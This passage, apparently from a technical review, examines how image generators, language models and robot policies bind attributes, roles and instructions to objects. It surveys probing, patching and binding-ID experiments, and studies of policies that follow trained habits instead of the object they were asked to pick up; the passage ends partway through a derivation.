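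At high coverage, the networks developed a simpler internal code, in which the vector for a red square was roughly the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "square". Uselis and colleagues prove that if such a code is exact, and some further conditions hold, seeing each value in just two combinations is enough to classify all the other combinations. This result applies to one object with two properties. It does not solve the problem of binding, because adding the vectors for two objects loses their arrangement, as it did for the horse and the astronaut.

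In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) find that simply increasing data and model size leads networks to recombine parts, as long as the training data sufficiently cover the space of possible tasks. Because of that condition, the two studies disagree less than their seemingly opposite conclusions suggest. Extra data can help a lot when it covers a wide range of combinations, but does little when it only adds pictures of the same few.

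A small robot study supports the same conclusion. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned a third of the possible commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. It succeeded on 85.1% of the commands it had not learned when there were 180 possible commands, but on only 29% when a smaller vocabulary allowed 48. The robot learned the same proportion in both cases, but each verb appeared in about ten learned commands on average in the larger set, compared with four in the smaller one.

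Of these experiments, those by Jeong and colleagues come closest to the scenes in image benchmarks because their generators draw several objects. The researchers withheld up to 80% of the combinations from training while keeping the total number of pictures about the same. Accuracy on new combinations rose with more data and fell as more combinations were withheld. The generators handled new pairings of colours with objects best, colours with counts less well, and colours with positions worst. A wrong colour tended to be similar to the right one and a wrong count was usually off by one, but wrong positions followed no clear pattern.

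They conclude that these failures reflect a fundamental limitation of current diffusion models. That goes further than the evidence, since more data helped at every level they tested, their largest dataset had 100,000 pictures, and they didn't test models much larger than about 90 million parameters.

The training objective can matter as well as the data. Farid and colleagues compared models that predict continuous values with MaskGIT, which builds an image by choosing each piece from a fixed list of codes. The continuous models recombined properties much better. Replacing MaskGIT's choice among codes with continuous predictions closed most of the gap. Language models also choose from a fixed list, but there is only weak evidence that this limits their ability to recombine what they learn. On a card puzzle that combined two rules learned separately, a version of Llama 3.2 that reasoned in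 continuous vectors solved 12.3% of cases, compared with 4.9% for one that reasoned in words.

### From coloured circles to large generators

Okawa and colleagues compare their small models to the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Like these animals, such models are useful for finding mechanisms, but researchers should test a result in a different system before assuming it holds there.

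Some evidence suggests that hidden abilities also exist in larger generators. Park and colleagues found that a simple form of overprompting helped Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce new combinations. The large gains from rewriting prompts for newer generators also fit the idea that an ordinary prompt can fail to elicit an ability the model already has. Neither result shows that the ability first appeared at a sharp turn in training, because nobody tracked those models during training as the experiments on small generators did.

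The data problem also appears in large generators. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on 1,500 realistic pictures, it got better at spatial relations but worse at counting, even as the training loss fell. In a more varied version of the team's own scenes, small models often drew only one of two objects that had not appeared together in training. Lovering and Pavlick had found the same kind of omission in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Redhardt and colleagues also report that a measure based on how easily a probe can recover a task's parts correlates with large image generators' failures to combine known concepts.

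Bradley's own search for local conditional scores in a large generator, SDXL, had mixed results. She gave it a prompt for a horse with a dog to its left and a cat to its right, then removed one word at a time and measured how the score changed at different pixels. Each word had almost the same influence everywhere, so the pixels on the left did not depend especially on "dog". SDXL also rarely put all three animals in the right places.

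She then looked for a similar separation in SDXL's internal features, where an art style and an animal might be independent even though both affect the same pixels. If the features met her conditions exactly, the changes that any two concepts cause would be at right angles, with a similarity of zero. Across 24 prompts, the similarity was 0.27 to 0.33 between concepts from different categories, such as an animal and a style, and 0.41 to 0.47 within a category. Bradley reads the difference as evidence of partial separation.

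These values are weak evidence that the features are independent, because all of them are well above zero, and even zero would not prove independence. The ratio of within-category to between-category similarity was 1.4 to 1.6 for the internal features, but it was already 1.42 for the pixels, where Bradley had found little separation. The high similarity within categories also suggests that the model may have trouble with requests that involve two animals, because it has to distinguish them to put the right one on the left or show the right one chasing the other.

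A second test avoids the problem of unknown training data. Bradley examined a text-to-image model trained on a known set of Flickr photographs and found similar ratios. The model could also draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, although no training picture showed one. This shows recombination from a text prompt, but jumping is a plausible role for a cow, so a candlestick jumping over a cow would be a harder test.

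These experiments differ most from the horse-and-astronaut example in the kind of combination they involve. A circle can be small whether or not it is blue, and an object on the left need not affect one on the right. Riding is different, because the rider's pose depends on the mount and the two figures overlap. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out relations of this kind. Researchers could test them by training a small generator on scenes in which simple figures ride one another, with every figure appearing in both roles but some ordered pairs left out. If the generator failed on a missing pair, they could edit its internal vectors at each stage of training, as Park and colleagues did, to see whether it could already draw the scene.

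## Inside the model: how parts are bound together

Park and colleagues could add a component for "blue" to their small model's vectors because they had designed its inputs. In a model trained on ordinary text, researchers first have to find where and how the model stores which parts of a text go together. They mostly use two methods, probing and patching.

### What probing and patching can prove

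A short text might say that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. A language model that reliably answers "Bangkok" when asked where Bob lives must somehow keep the two pairs apart.

To probe for the pairing, researchers run the model on many such texts with different names and countries, save the activations $h$ at a chosen word, and train a classifier to name the first person's country. A linear probe computes

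$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

and learns only $W$ and $b$, while the model stays as it was. A probe that knew only which two countries the text mentioned could guess between them and score 50%. If the probe does much better than that on new texts, the activations contain the pairing. The model may still not use it to answer.

Patching tests whether the activations at a particular word control the model's answer. In one example, the first text says that Alice lives in the capital of France, and the second says that Carol lives in the capital of Italy. Researchers run the model on the second text and save the activations at "Italy". They then run the first text and replace the activations at "France" with the saved ones. If the model now answers that Alice lives in Rome, the activations at that word control its answer. This is stronger evidence than deleting the activations and watching the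 model fail, because researchers can predict the specific new answer. But the patched model is in a state that no real text would have produced, and it may behave in ways it otherwise never would. A patch that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, since the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

The two methods can give different results. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, each with a trait such as patience. At the end of each sentence, their probe could decode the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well, the latter from a nearly unrelated direction in the activations. Yet when asked for the name of the character with a given trait, the model used only the copy stored at that character's own description. It used the other copy for different questions, such as who came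 after Alice or whether two neighbours had conflicting traits. A model can use a piece of information for one task and ignore it for another, so a test of causal control has to be run on the task in question.

This limit may also affect what models can understand. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models the text "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks" and asked what Bob prepares. Both pairs in the first sentence (Alice with preparing food, Bob with consuming it) become complete only at the word "food", so the model has to store both there. Open-weight models scored near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly, but nobody has traced how they did it.

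### Binding IDs

The best-known account of how language models keep such pairs apart comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They propose that the model attaches matching tags, called *binding IDs*, to things that belong together. For Alice and Bob, it would work like this:

1. The activations at "Alice" encode Alice and tag 0, and the activations at "France" encode France and tag 0.
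2. The activations at "Bob" and "Thailand" encode those words and tag 1.
3. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's tag, finds Thailand and gives its capital.

The tag contains nothing about Alice or France. It records only that they go together. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that the model simply adds it to the vector for the word's content:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

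Here $e$ is an entity such as Alice, $a$ is an attribute such as France, and $k$ is the tag's number. Addition alone lost the arrangement in Smolensky's scheme because everything ended up in one vector. A language model keeps a separate vector for each word, so adding a tag to each is enough to preserve the arrangement.

One of the account's two predictions is *factorisability*, which means that each word's activations should contain everything the model needs about that part of the pair. Replacing the activations at "France" with those at "Italy" from another text should therefore change Alice's city to Rome and leave Bob's unchanged. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA 30B by replacing the activations for the name, the country or both, and the results matched the prediction in each case.

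The other prediction is *position independence*. If the model matches tags, the position of the tagged activations in the text shouldn't matter. Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information attached to the two names until the names had swapped places, and the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries slightly favoured whichever country came later, regardless of who lived there.

The most direct experiment changes only the tags. Averaging the difference between the second country's activations and the first's over many texts removes most of the information about particular countries and leaves roughly $b_A(1)-b_A(0)$. Adding this difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that matched the original text.

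| Question about | No change | Country tags swapped | Name tags swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 99% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Second person | 100% | 3% | 1% | 99% |

The last column is the most convincing because swapping both sets of tags restored the original answers. If the edits had merely damaged the model, swapping both should have made things worse. Edits with random vectors left accuracy at 97% or higher.

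Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and IDs from one task also worked in others. However, they found a question-answering task that the model solved with a different mechanism, so binding IDs are common but not universal.

### Order of mention

Feng and Steinhardt's experiments don't show what distinguishes one tag from another. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tags largely encode the order in which the text mentions things. They gave Llama 2 texts about seven boxes. One text puts the coffee in Box Z, then a stone in Box M, a map in Box H and a coat in Box L. In the middle layers, one direction in the activations tracked the order in which the boxes appeared. Moving Box Z's activations one step along this direction made the model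 answer that Box Z contained the stone, and two steps gave the map. On this text, the third step gave the map again instead of the coat, but the other five steps gave the right object.

This fits with position independence if the model encodes the order in the tags as it processes the input, because moving the activations afterwards wouldn't change the tags.

A question's activations also identify a fact by its position in the list, as Zhou (2026) showed in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*. Zhou measured the average change in activations when a question about the first fact becomes one about the second, then added that change to the activations for questions about new lists of four facts. If a list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", this edit should make the model answer a question about Petra with "amaranth". Across all pairs of positions, such edits produced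 the predicted answer 84.1% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% in Gemma 3 4B and 36.2% in Llama 3.1 8B. Random edits of the same size almost never did.

The count is based on facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact, and the activations for questions about people like her matched the second fact at least 96% of the time. For facts that relate two people, such as "Alice loves Bob", the activations encoded both which fact the question was about and whether it asked for the person who loves or the person who is loved. A model needs the same distinction between roles to tell a rider from a mount, although here the question itself specified the role.

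### When position stops working

Zhou concludes that models find a fact by its order of mention and not by the name in the question, but this seems to hold mainly for short lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed a patch that produces a different answer for each way a model might look up a fact.

One text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. Another says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the activations at the end of the second question into the model as it processed the first text. Without the patch, the answer is "tea". With it, the answer depends on what the copied activations contain:

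| Type of retrieval | What the activations contain | Answer from the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second pair" | Jam |
| Lexical | "The pair with Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A direct pointer to "pie" | Pie |

The reflexive pointer exists because these models read from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because that word comes later. If someone then asks who loves tea, the model can't find "Tim" by searching for a name whose activations contain information about tea, so an earlier step has to supply a pointer to Tim.

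In lists of 20 pairs, positional retrieval determined the answer when the patch pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When the patch pointed to the middle, positional retrieval accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the other two kinds of retrieval had more influence. Many of the remaining answers came from pairs close to the indicated position, so the positional signal was still present but less precise. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

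Positional retrieval therefore works well when the list is short or the item is near either end. Zhou's lists mostly had four facts, which are easy to tell apart by position. Lexical retrieval may also contribute to the lower success rates for Gemma and Llama, because Zhou's edit changes the position but leaves Petra's name in the question. If models use the same mechanisms for instructions, they should be most likely to mix up the middle items of a long request, usually with neighbouring items.

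A single order isn't enough when each person or object has several properties. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies how Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B represent texts that give several facts about each person, such as where Sean and Jose came from and where they live now. The activations for the cities formed a grid, with the person's number along one axis and the relation's number along the other. Editing the activations along either axis raised the scores of the answers the grid predicted and lowered those of the original answers. Disturbing the activations within the grid greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbing them in random directions had little effect. A request that gives each of several objects a colour, a count and a place has the same structure.

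### How training on images changes the shortcut

A model can get every answer right in training by counting positions, then fail on longer lists. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a small transformer. The model might read a list containing a red circle and a green triangle, then read that the circle is item A and the triangle is item B, and have to answer which item is red. It learned to do this perfectly for up to eight shapes, but its accuracy on longer lists averaged 37.2%.

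The researchers then trained the model further, first on images of the shapes instead of written descriptions and then on a mixture of images and text, still with no more than eight shapes. Its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%. Patches like those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that the model relied almost entirely on position before this training and mostly matched content afterward. Buzeta and colleagues suggest that the images caused this change because they have no fixed reading order.

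Images also expose a model to a wider range of positions, because the image encoder turns each picture into many tokens. To test this explanation, Buzeta and colleagues trained the text-only model with meaningless tokens between the pairs. Accuracy on longer lists rose by about 20 points to 57.5%, compared with the 32 points that image training added. Much of the benefit of images may therefore come from making position less reliable, which other kinds of training can also do. Combining images with the meaningless tokens gave the best result, 83.6%.

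Larger models show a similar pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B, which was also trained on images, scored 76.0% on a text-only retrieval task, compared with 62.6% for the language model it was built on. Buzeta and colleagues found that such vision-language models also rely less on position than the original language models. This comparison is less controlled because the additional training differed in more than the inclusion of images.

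### Do text encoders discard the arrangement?

Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, use a text encoder from CLIP. CLIP has one encoder for text and one for images, trained to give matching captions and pictures similar vectors. A caption's nouns and adjectives are usually enough to find the right picture, so this training does little to make CLIP encode which adjective goes with which noun.

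In tests, CLIP often behaves as if it didn't track which attribute belongs to which object. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, gave it pictures of two objects, pairing each picture with a correct caption and one that swapped the objects' colours or other attributes. CLIP picked the correct caption 50% to 56% of the time, hardly better than guessing. This is what one would expect from a *bag of words*, a representation that records which words occur but not how they combine.

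However, Koishigarina and colleagues also found the missing pairing of attributes with objects in CLIP's vectors. A probe could identify a given object's attribute at least 99% of the time from the text vector and at least 95% of the time from the image vector. They compare this with 12% for a random guess among eight attributes. This baseline makes the result look stronger than it is, because guessing between the two attributes present would already score about 50%. As a control, they also trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Probes still scored 85% on the text vectors and 66% on the image vectors. Evidently, an encoder can retain some of the pairing without being trained to, or a probe can reconstruct it from other traces.

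Their second experiment is more persuasive. They multiplied every text vector by a single trained matrix and left both encoders unchanged. On simple computer-generated scenes, CLIP's accuracy at choosing the correct caption over the swapped one rose from 58% to 95%. A fixed matrix can rearrange the information in a vector but can't add information about an individual caption, so the pairing must already have been in the text vector, in a form that CLIP's comparison with images didn't use. On realistic captions with swapped parts, accuracy rose less, from 62% to 74%.

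CLIP's failure to match captions to pictures is a weak explanation for a generator's failure to draw what captions describe, because a generator doesn't use CLIP's comparison between the two. It processes the text vectors with its own trained layers, which could in principle learn to extract which property belongs to which object. But the training pictures may do as little to train those layers to do this as CLIP's training did for CLIP.

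Encoders taken from language models should have an advantage, because predicting text requires attention to word order, but they don't remove the problem. *CCG Diffusion* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Sana, a generator that uses a language model as its encoder, drew "a blue banana and a green vase" as a yellow banana and a blue vase. A training prior could explain the yellow banana, but not why the vase came out blue instead of green. The vase's color suggests that the generator kept the word "blue" but attached it to the wrong object.

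Reading direction may also matter. In an encoder that reads from left to right, the vector for "horse" in "a horse riding an astronaut" is the same as in "a horse ridden by an astronaut", because the two prompts don't differ until after that word. The later vectors have to encode whether the horse is riding or being ridden, and the image component has to connect that information with the horse.

### Two ways to put a colour on an object

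When the image component attends to the prompt, the mixture that image region $i$ takes in is

$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

Here $q_i$ is a vector computed from the region, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are computed from word $j$, and $d$ is the length of $q_i$ and $k_j$. The weight $a_{ij}$ determines how much of $v_j$ the region takes in. The region that will become the banana can get the right colour either by giving a high weight to "blue" and a low one to "green", or by taking in a vector for "banana" that already encodes blue.

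Yamaki and colleagues intervene on the weights. Their method parses the prompt and adjusts the unfinished image so that "blue" and "banana" influence the same regions, while "blue" and "vase" influence different ones. It scored higher on both Stable Diffusion and Sana than the other methods they tested for attribute binding. But it also rewrites the prompt, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from changing the weights.

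Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, found both ways of combining information in small generators, though for spatial relations instead of colours. They trained the generators from scratch on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". The generators were diffusion transformers, which process pieces of the image with the same kind of network as a language model, and they differed mainly in their text encoders.

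One encoder gave each word a fixed random vector and added the word's position in the prompt, so the generator had to compute the relation itself. One attention component used the relation word to mark the area where the first shape belonged, and a later component used that mark to retrieve the right shape. Blocking the first component's access to the relation words cut the accuracy of spatial relations from 67% to 33%.

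With T5, an encoder taken from a language model, the generator read the relation from the vector for the second shape. Hiding the relation words from the generator had little effect, because T5 had already mixed their meaning into that vector. The researchers estimated the part of the vector that stood for "lower left", subtracted it and added the part for "lower right". The generator then moved the objects to match, without changing their shapes or colours. This is close to the standard for a goal representation, since the requested relation could be identified in the vector and editing that vector changed the relation in the picture.

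The T5 version was also fragile. The table shows what happened when Wang and colleagues added "the" before the second shape.

| Encoder | Prompt | Colours on the right shapes | Relation right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with word order | Usual | 85.5% | 84.3% |
| Random vectors with word order | With "the" | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| T5 | Usual | 82.0% | 80.8% |
| T5 | With "the" | 89.4% | 49.8% |
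| Random vectors without word order | Usual | 41.5% | 20.7% |

The bottom row shows a true bag of words, which produced most of the right colours and shapes but usually combined them incorrectly. The T5 generator given an extra "the" still put the colours on the right shapes, and it could draw all the relations. But the extra word changed the vector for the second shape, and the generator placed the shapes as if the relation had changed. In pictures 128 pixels wide, the first shape was on average about 34 pixels too far left relative to the second. The error arises between two components that each work well on familiar prompts, but from the pictures alone, the generator would seem bad at spatial relations.

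The size of this effect may differ in a generator trained on more varied captions, which would have more practice with words like "the". Wang and colleagues did find signs of a similar arrangement in PixArt-Sigma, a larger generator, where both the relation words and the object words carried spatial information. But PixArt-Sigma showed substantial ability to draw relations for only eight of the 30 object pairs they tried.

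### Following a colour through a large generator

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, traced how FLUX.1, an open diffusion transformer, handles requests such as "a white stop sign", which it often draws in red. They trained small networks to imitate parts of the generator using *features*, units that are mostly inactive and often respond to one recognisable thing, such as red regions. With the attention weights held fixed, the input $h^*$ to one feature is a sum of contributions $A_s$ from earlier features, the original inputs and errors in the imitation, plus a constant $b$:

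$$h^*=b+\sum_s A_s$$

The colour takes the following route:

1. The text encoder turns "white", "stop" and "sign" into vectors.
2. In the generator's early layers, features associated with red become active at the words "stop sign", although the prompt never mentions red. Features for white become active too.
3. Both sets affect an image feature that responds to red regions. The stop sign features increase its activity and the white ones reduce it.
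4. The increase often outweighs the reduction, and the later layers turn the result into a red sign.

The prompt has most of its influence in the early steps. FLUX.1 made each picture in four steps, and the share of contributions from text fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Suppressing text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures when done in the first two steps, and from none when done in the last two.

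Mazur and colleagues then tested whether weakening the red signals would help the generator produce the requested colour. Across eight prompts for objects in unusual colours, the unmodified generator produced the right colour 36.2% of the time. Suppressing the red image feature raised this to 56.2%, and suppressing three text features from the trace as well raised it to 82.1%. So in many of its failures, the generator had represented the requested colour, but a prior from training had outweighed it.

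The intervention also damaged the object in 13.8% of the pictures. It did so every time for a blue strawberry on a white plate, perhaps because redness is part of how the generator represents a strawberry. Choosing the extra features by how often they were active alongside the red feature worked nearly as well, at 76.7%, but damaged more objects. The intervention can therefore succeed without every detail of the trace being right.

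The trace also leaves out much of what matters for binding. It treats the attention weights as given, so it doesn't show why an image region attends to one word rather than another. On average, the earlier features in the final graph account for 46% of the input to an image feature. A prompt with one coloured object tests whether the requested colour overrides the object's usual one, but not whether the generator can match two colours to the right objects.

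### Properties that come from a reference image

Newer generators can take a picture as part of the request. In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) gave FLUX.2 a plain coloured picture with an instruction such as "draw an elephant in this color". The words don't name the colour, so the generator has to take it from the picture and apply it to the elephant.

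Ge and colleagues copied the activations at the text positions from a run with a reference picture into a run with an empty prompt and no picture. The new image showed the reference colour every time and the reference style 91.8% of the time, but never the identity of a person in the reference. By blocking attention between different parts of the input, they found that colour and style depended mainly on the text positions' access to the reference, while exact identity depended on the new image's direct access to it. Copying text activations from one editing run to another also transferred colour and style but not identity.

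So an instructed goal may be represented in more than one place. If someone asks for a particular woman in the style of a particular painting, the style may reach the image through the text positions while her face reaches it directly. Information in the text positions may also be stored away from the word it relates to. Ge and colleagues found much of the reference information in padding, the empty positions that fill out a short prompt. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) likewise reports that a prompt's meaning doesn't simply stay attached to the words that encode it. A probe applied only to the word "elephant" could miss the requested colour even if the colour information strongly controls the picture.

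These tests show that a property of the reference can carry over to the new image, but they don't test whether FLUX.2 could take two colours from two references and put each on the right object.

### Binding a fact and binding a goal

Most of the language model studies test whether a model can retrieve a stated fact, but an instruction can contain the same kind of pairs. If a user writes "Send Alice a letter in French and Bob one in Thai", the model has to keep each language with the right person and retrieve "Thai" when it starts Bob's letter. It probably uses at least some of the same mechanisms for this, especially since Feng and Steinhardt's tags worked across several tasks.

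But a question such as "Where does Bob live?" specifies which pair to retrieve and when. With an instruction, the model has to determine when each pair applies and then act on it over many words. It can also retrieve an instruction without acting on it, as Gemma did in Kariyappa and Suh's test of an English-only rule. The sentence "The manager told Sam to send Alice a letter in French and Bob one in Thai" contains the same pairs but doesn't instruct the model to write anything. Binding tags could represent both this sentence and the instruction correctly without determining which one is a goal.

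*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) uses a test closer to instructions. Ravulapalli and Chadha listed several entities with a one-word task for each, added distracting text, and asked the model to complete "The task for X is:". Among models with up to 3 billion parameters, the number of entity-task pairs at which recall fell halfway to chance grew roughly as the 0.82 power of model size. In a separate test of models with up to 12 billion parameters, the median limit was 3 pairs for older models and 16 for newer ones. Limited recall also limits instruction following, since a model that can't recall an entity's task can do it only by luck. Ravulapalli and Chadha distinguish recalling a task from carrying it out. Their measure was 16 pairs for OLMo-2-7B both before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The measure is coarse, but this suggests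 that the training improved something other than the capacity to hold the pairs.

An equivalent of Feng and Steinhardt's experiment for instructions could use the two letters:

- The instructions should come in reversed pairs, with Alice's letter in French in one and in Thai in the other. Both arrangements should be equally ordinary, so that a training prior can't decide the result.
- Researchers should swap only the tags on the two languages and let the model write both letters. If the tags control the goal, the languages should switch. Swapping the tags on the names as well should switch them back, and random edits should do nothing.
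- They should apply the same edit and ask the model which language each letter is supposed to be in. If its answer changes but the letters don't, the tags control what the model reports about the goal and not what it does.
- They should repeat the edit on the sentence about Sam while the model does an unrelated task. A state that represents the pairs in both texts but affects the model's actions in only one would help to separate the content of a goal from its adoption.
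- The letters should sometimes come in a different order from the names in the instruction, to distinguish retrieval by position from retrieval by name.

Part of this is easier with image generators, because a prompt is already a request and the picture shows what the generator did with it. When Wang and colleagues edited the vector for the second shape to change the instructed arrangement, the generator drew the new arrangement. A similar test for riding would use two animals that the generator can already draw in either role. Researchers would swap the information in the text vectors about which animal is riding, then check whether the animals change places but stay the same species and colour.

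## Robot policies: when the instructed target is encoded but does not control the action

Robots make it easier to tell which goal a model acted on, because the arm has to pick one object. Researchers can leave the objects on a table in place and change one word of the instruction, from "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" to "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". Both tasks need much the same movements. If the policy can handle both objects but the arm still takes the ketchup after the change, poor motor skill is an unlikely explanation.

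### Asking for a different object

Jiang and colleagues ran this test on ten simulated scenes from LIBERO-Object, part of a widely used benchmark for robot arms. Each scene's original task names one object to pick up. They instead asked for each of the five other objects in turn, all visible, within reach and present somewhere in the training data. They also tested two of the policies on real robots in six scenes. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 are vision-language-action models, while FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world action models. The table gives percentages of trials. "Reached for" means the arm made a committed approach to an object or tried to handle it.

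| Policy | Reached for original object | Completed original task | Reached for requested object | Completed requested task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.5 | 90.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| FastWAM | 98.3 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 96.3 | 84.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| π0.5, real robot | 80.8 | 74.2 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 94.2 | 90.8 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

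The robot arms mostly completed the wrong task. FastWAM put the original object in the basket in 95.0% of trials and never completed the requested task. All of these policies reached for the requested object less often than if they had chosen among the six objects at random, which would have selected it about 17% of the time.

### How much the wording matters

Other changes to the wording did affect the policies, so they do not ignore the instruction entirely. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the object names with random nouns, such as "volcano", and replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence. The next table shows how often each policy still completed the original task in LIBERO-Object.

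| Policy | Original instruction | Random nouns | Another object in the scene | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2 | 96.6 | 69.5 | 64.9 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 90.9 | 52.8 |
| FastWAM | 100.0 | 92.6 | 95.0 | 87.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6 | 83.4 | 84.4 | 49.2 |

An unrelated sentence disrupted the original task more than a request for a different object did. Apparently the familiar form of the instruction helps trigger the trained behaviour, while the noun in it hardly matters. For every policy except π0.5, naming another object on the table had about the same effect as using random nouns. This comparison is rough, because the instructions with random nouns also replaced the word "basket".

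The same policies depended heavily on language in LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene. An unrelated sentence cut their success there from at least 97% to between 4% and 12%. Fang and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they deleted the instruction. π0.5 still completed 51.7% of tasks across four LIBERO suites, and another vision-language-action model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 69.1%. On LIBERO-Goal, both completed only about 10%, the rate expected from picking one of the ten tasks at random. So these policies can use instructions, and they learned to do so where the scene alone didn't identify the task.

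### LIBERO-CF and counterfactual action guidance

Fang and colleagues used a similar test before Jiang and colleagues did. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, gives counterfactual instructions for 50 tasks in existing LIBERO scenes. Some ask for background objects, some have several steps, and some involve objects that the policy never saw in fine-tuning. The benchmark records whether each run completes the requested task or the scene's original task instead. π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of runs and the original one in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. Some of π0.5's failures were in execution, since its gripper touched the requested object in 30.8% of runs.

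As a remedy, they propose *counterfactual action guidance*, which adapts the classifier-free guidance of image generators to movements:

$$a=a_{\text{vision}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{full}}-a_{\text{vision}})$$

Here $a_{\text{full}}$ is the movement predicted from the images and the instruction, and $a_{\text{vision}}$ is the movement predicted from the images alone. A weight $\omega$ above 1 amplifies the instruction's effect on the movement. With a separately trained vision-only policy and a weight of 1.5, π0.5's success at the requested tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, while its completion of the original tasks fell from 60.9% to 36.2%, so the guidance disrupted the old behaviour more than it produced the new one. Because guidance can only amplify an existing difference, the gain also suggests that the instruction was already shifting the movement in the right direction. In OpenVLA-OFT this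 shift must have been tiny, since even a weight of 3 raised success to only 2.1%.

Guidance can also make a policy worse at following instructions. Guo, Xie and colleagues built a benchmark in *RoboFollow* (2026) whose training scenes each allow between 4 and 16 tasks, so that a policy can't infer the task from the scene. On one set of these scenes, a guidance weight of 1.5 lowered π0.5's score for choosing the right target on familiar tasks from 93.6% to 43.6%. They attribute the drop to the policy having to guess among many tasks when it has no instruction, which makes the difference that guidance amplifies mostly noise. If so, guidance works best when the policy has one dominant habit to counteract.

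### What the probes of the instruction found

If a policy told to pick up the milk reaches for the ketchup, its activations might no longer encode which object the instruction named. To check, Jiang and colleagues averaged the activations over the instruction's words in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and trained linear probes to identify the named object. The probes were almost always right, both before and after the policies' fine-tuning on robot tasks.

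This result rules out a complete loss of the target's identity but shows little else. The averaged activations included those for the word "milk", so the probe could succeed if some trace of the word survived, even if the policy had not connected the word to the carton on the table.

Jiang and colleagues looked for signs of why the arm had not followed the instructions. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's activations for the instruction grouped by the object it named, but afterwards they grouped by scene in the middle layers. Instruction words also made a fairly small contribution to the part of π0.5 that generates movements, between 25.6% and 27.9% on LIBERO and about 1.7% on another simulated benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0. Jiang and colleagues say that none of this establishes a cause, and a share of 26% isn't obviously small given how few of the inputs are words.

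Later evidence gives another reason to distrust measures of attention. Ji, Chen and colleagues (*Beyond Linear Decodability*, 2026) measured how much OpenWAM, a world action model, attended to the words that distinguished one instruction from another. They found no detectable correlation between this attention and success. After further training made the policy better at following instructions, its attention to those words fell by about a fifth.

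### An instruction signal and a prior signal

Ji and colleagues suggest that the requested object influences these policies, but that a competing influence is stronger. They separate the two by comparing a policy's activations for the same image under two instructions.

Suppose that a table holds objects A and B, and that the policy always goes for B because of its training. Let $x_{j,i}$ be the activation at the image patches that show object $i$ when the instruction names object $j$. They assume that each activation is a sum:

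$$x_{A,A}=v_A+I,\qquad x_{A,B}=v_B+P$$
$$x_{B,A}=v_A,\qquad x_{B,B}=v_B+P+I$$

The terms $v_A$ and $v_B$ represent what the objects look like. The prior signal $P$ stays on B whatever the instruction, while the instruction signal $I$ moves to whichever object the instruction names. These signals resemble the binding tags that Feng and Steinhardt found in language models, except that here two tags compete for control of the arm.

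The next step is to subtract B's activation from A's under each instruction. When the instruction names A, the result is

$$\Delta_A=(v_A+I)-(v_B+P)$$

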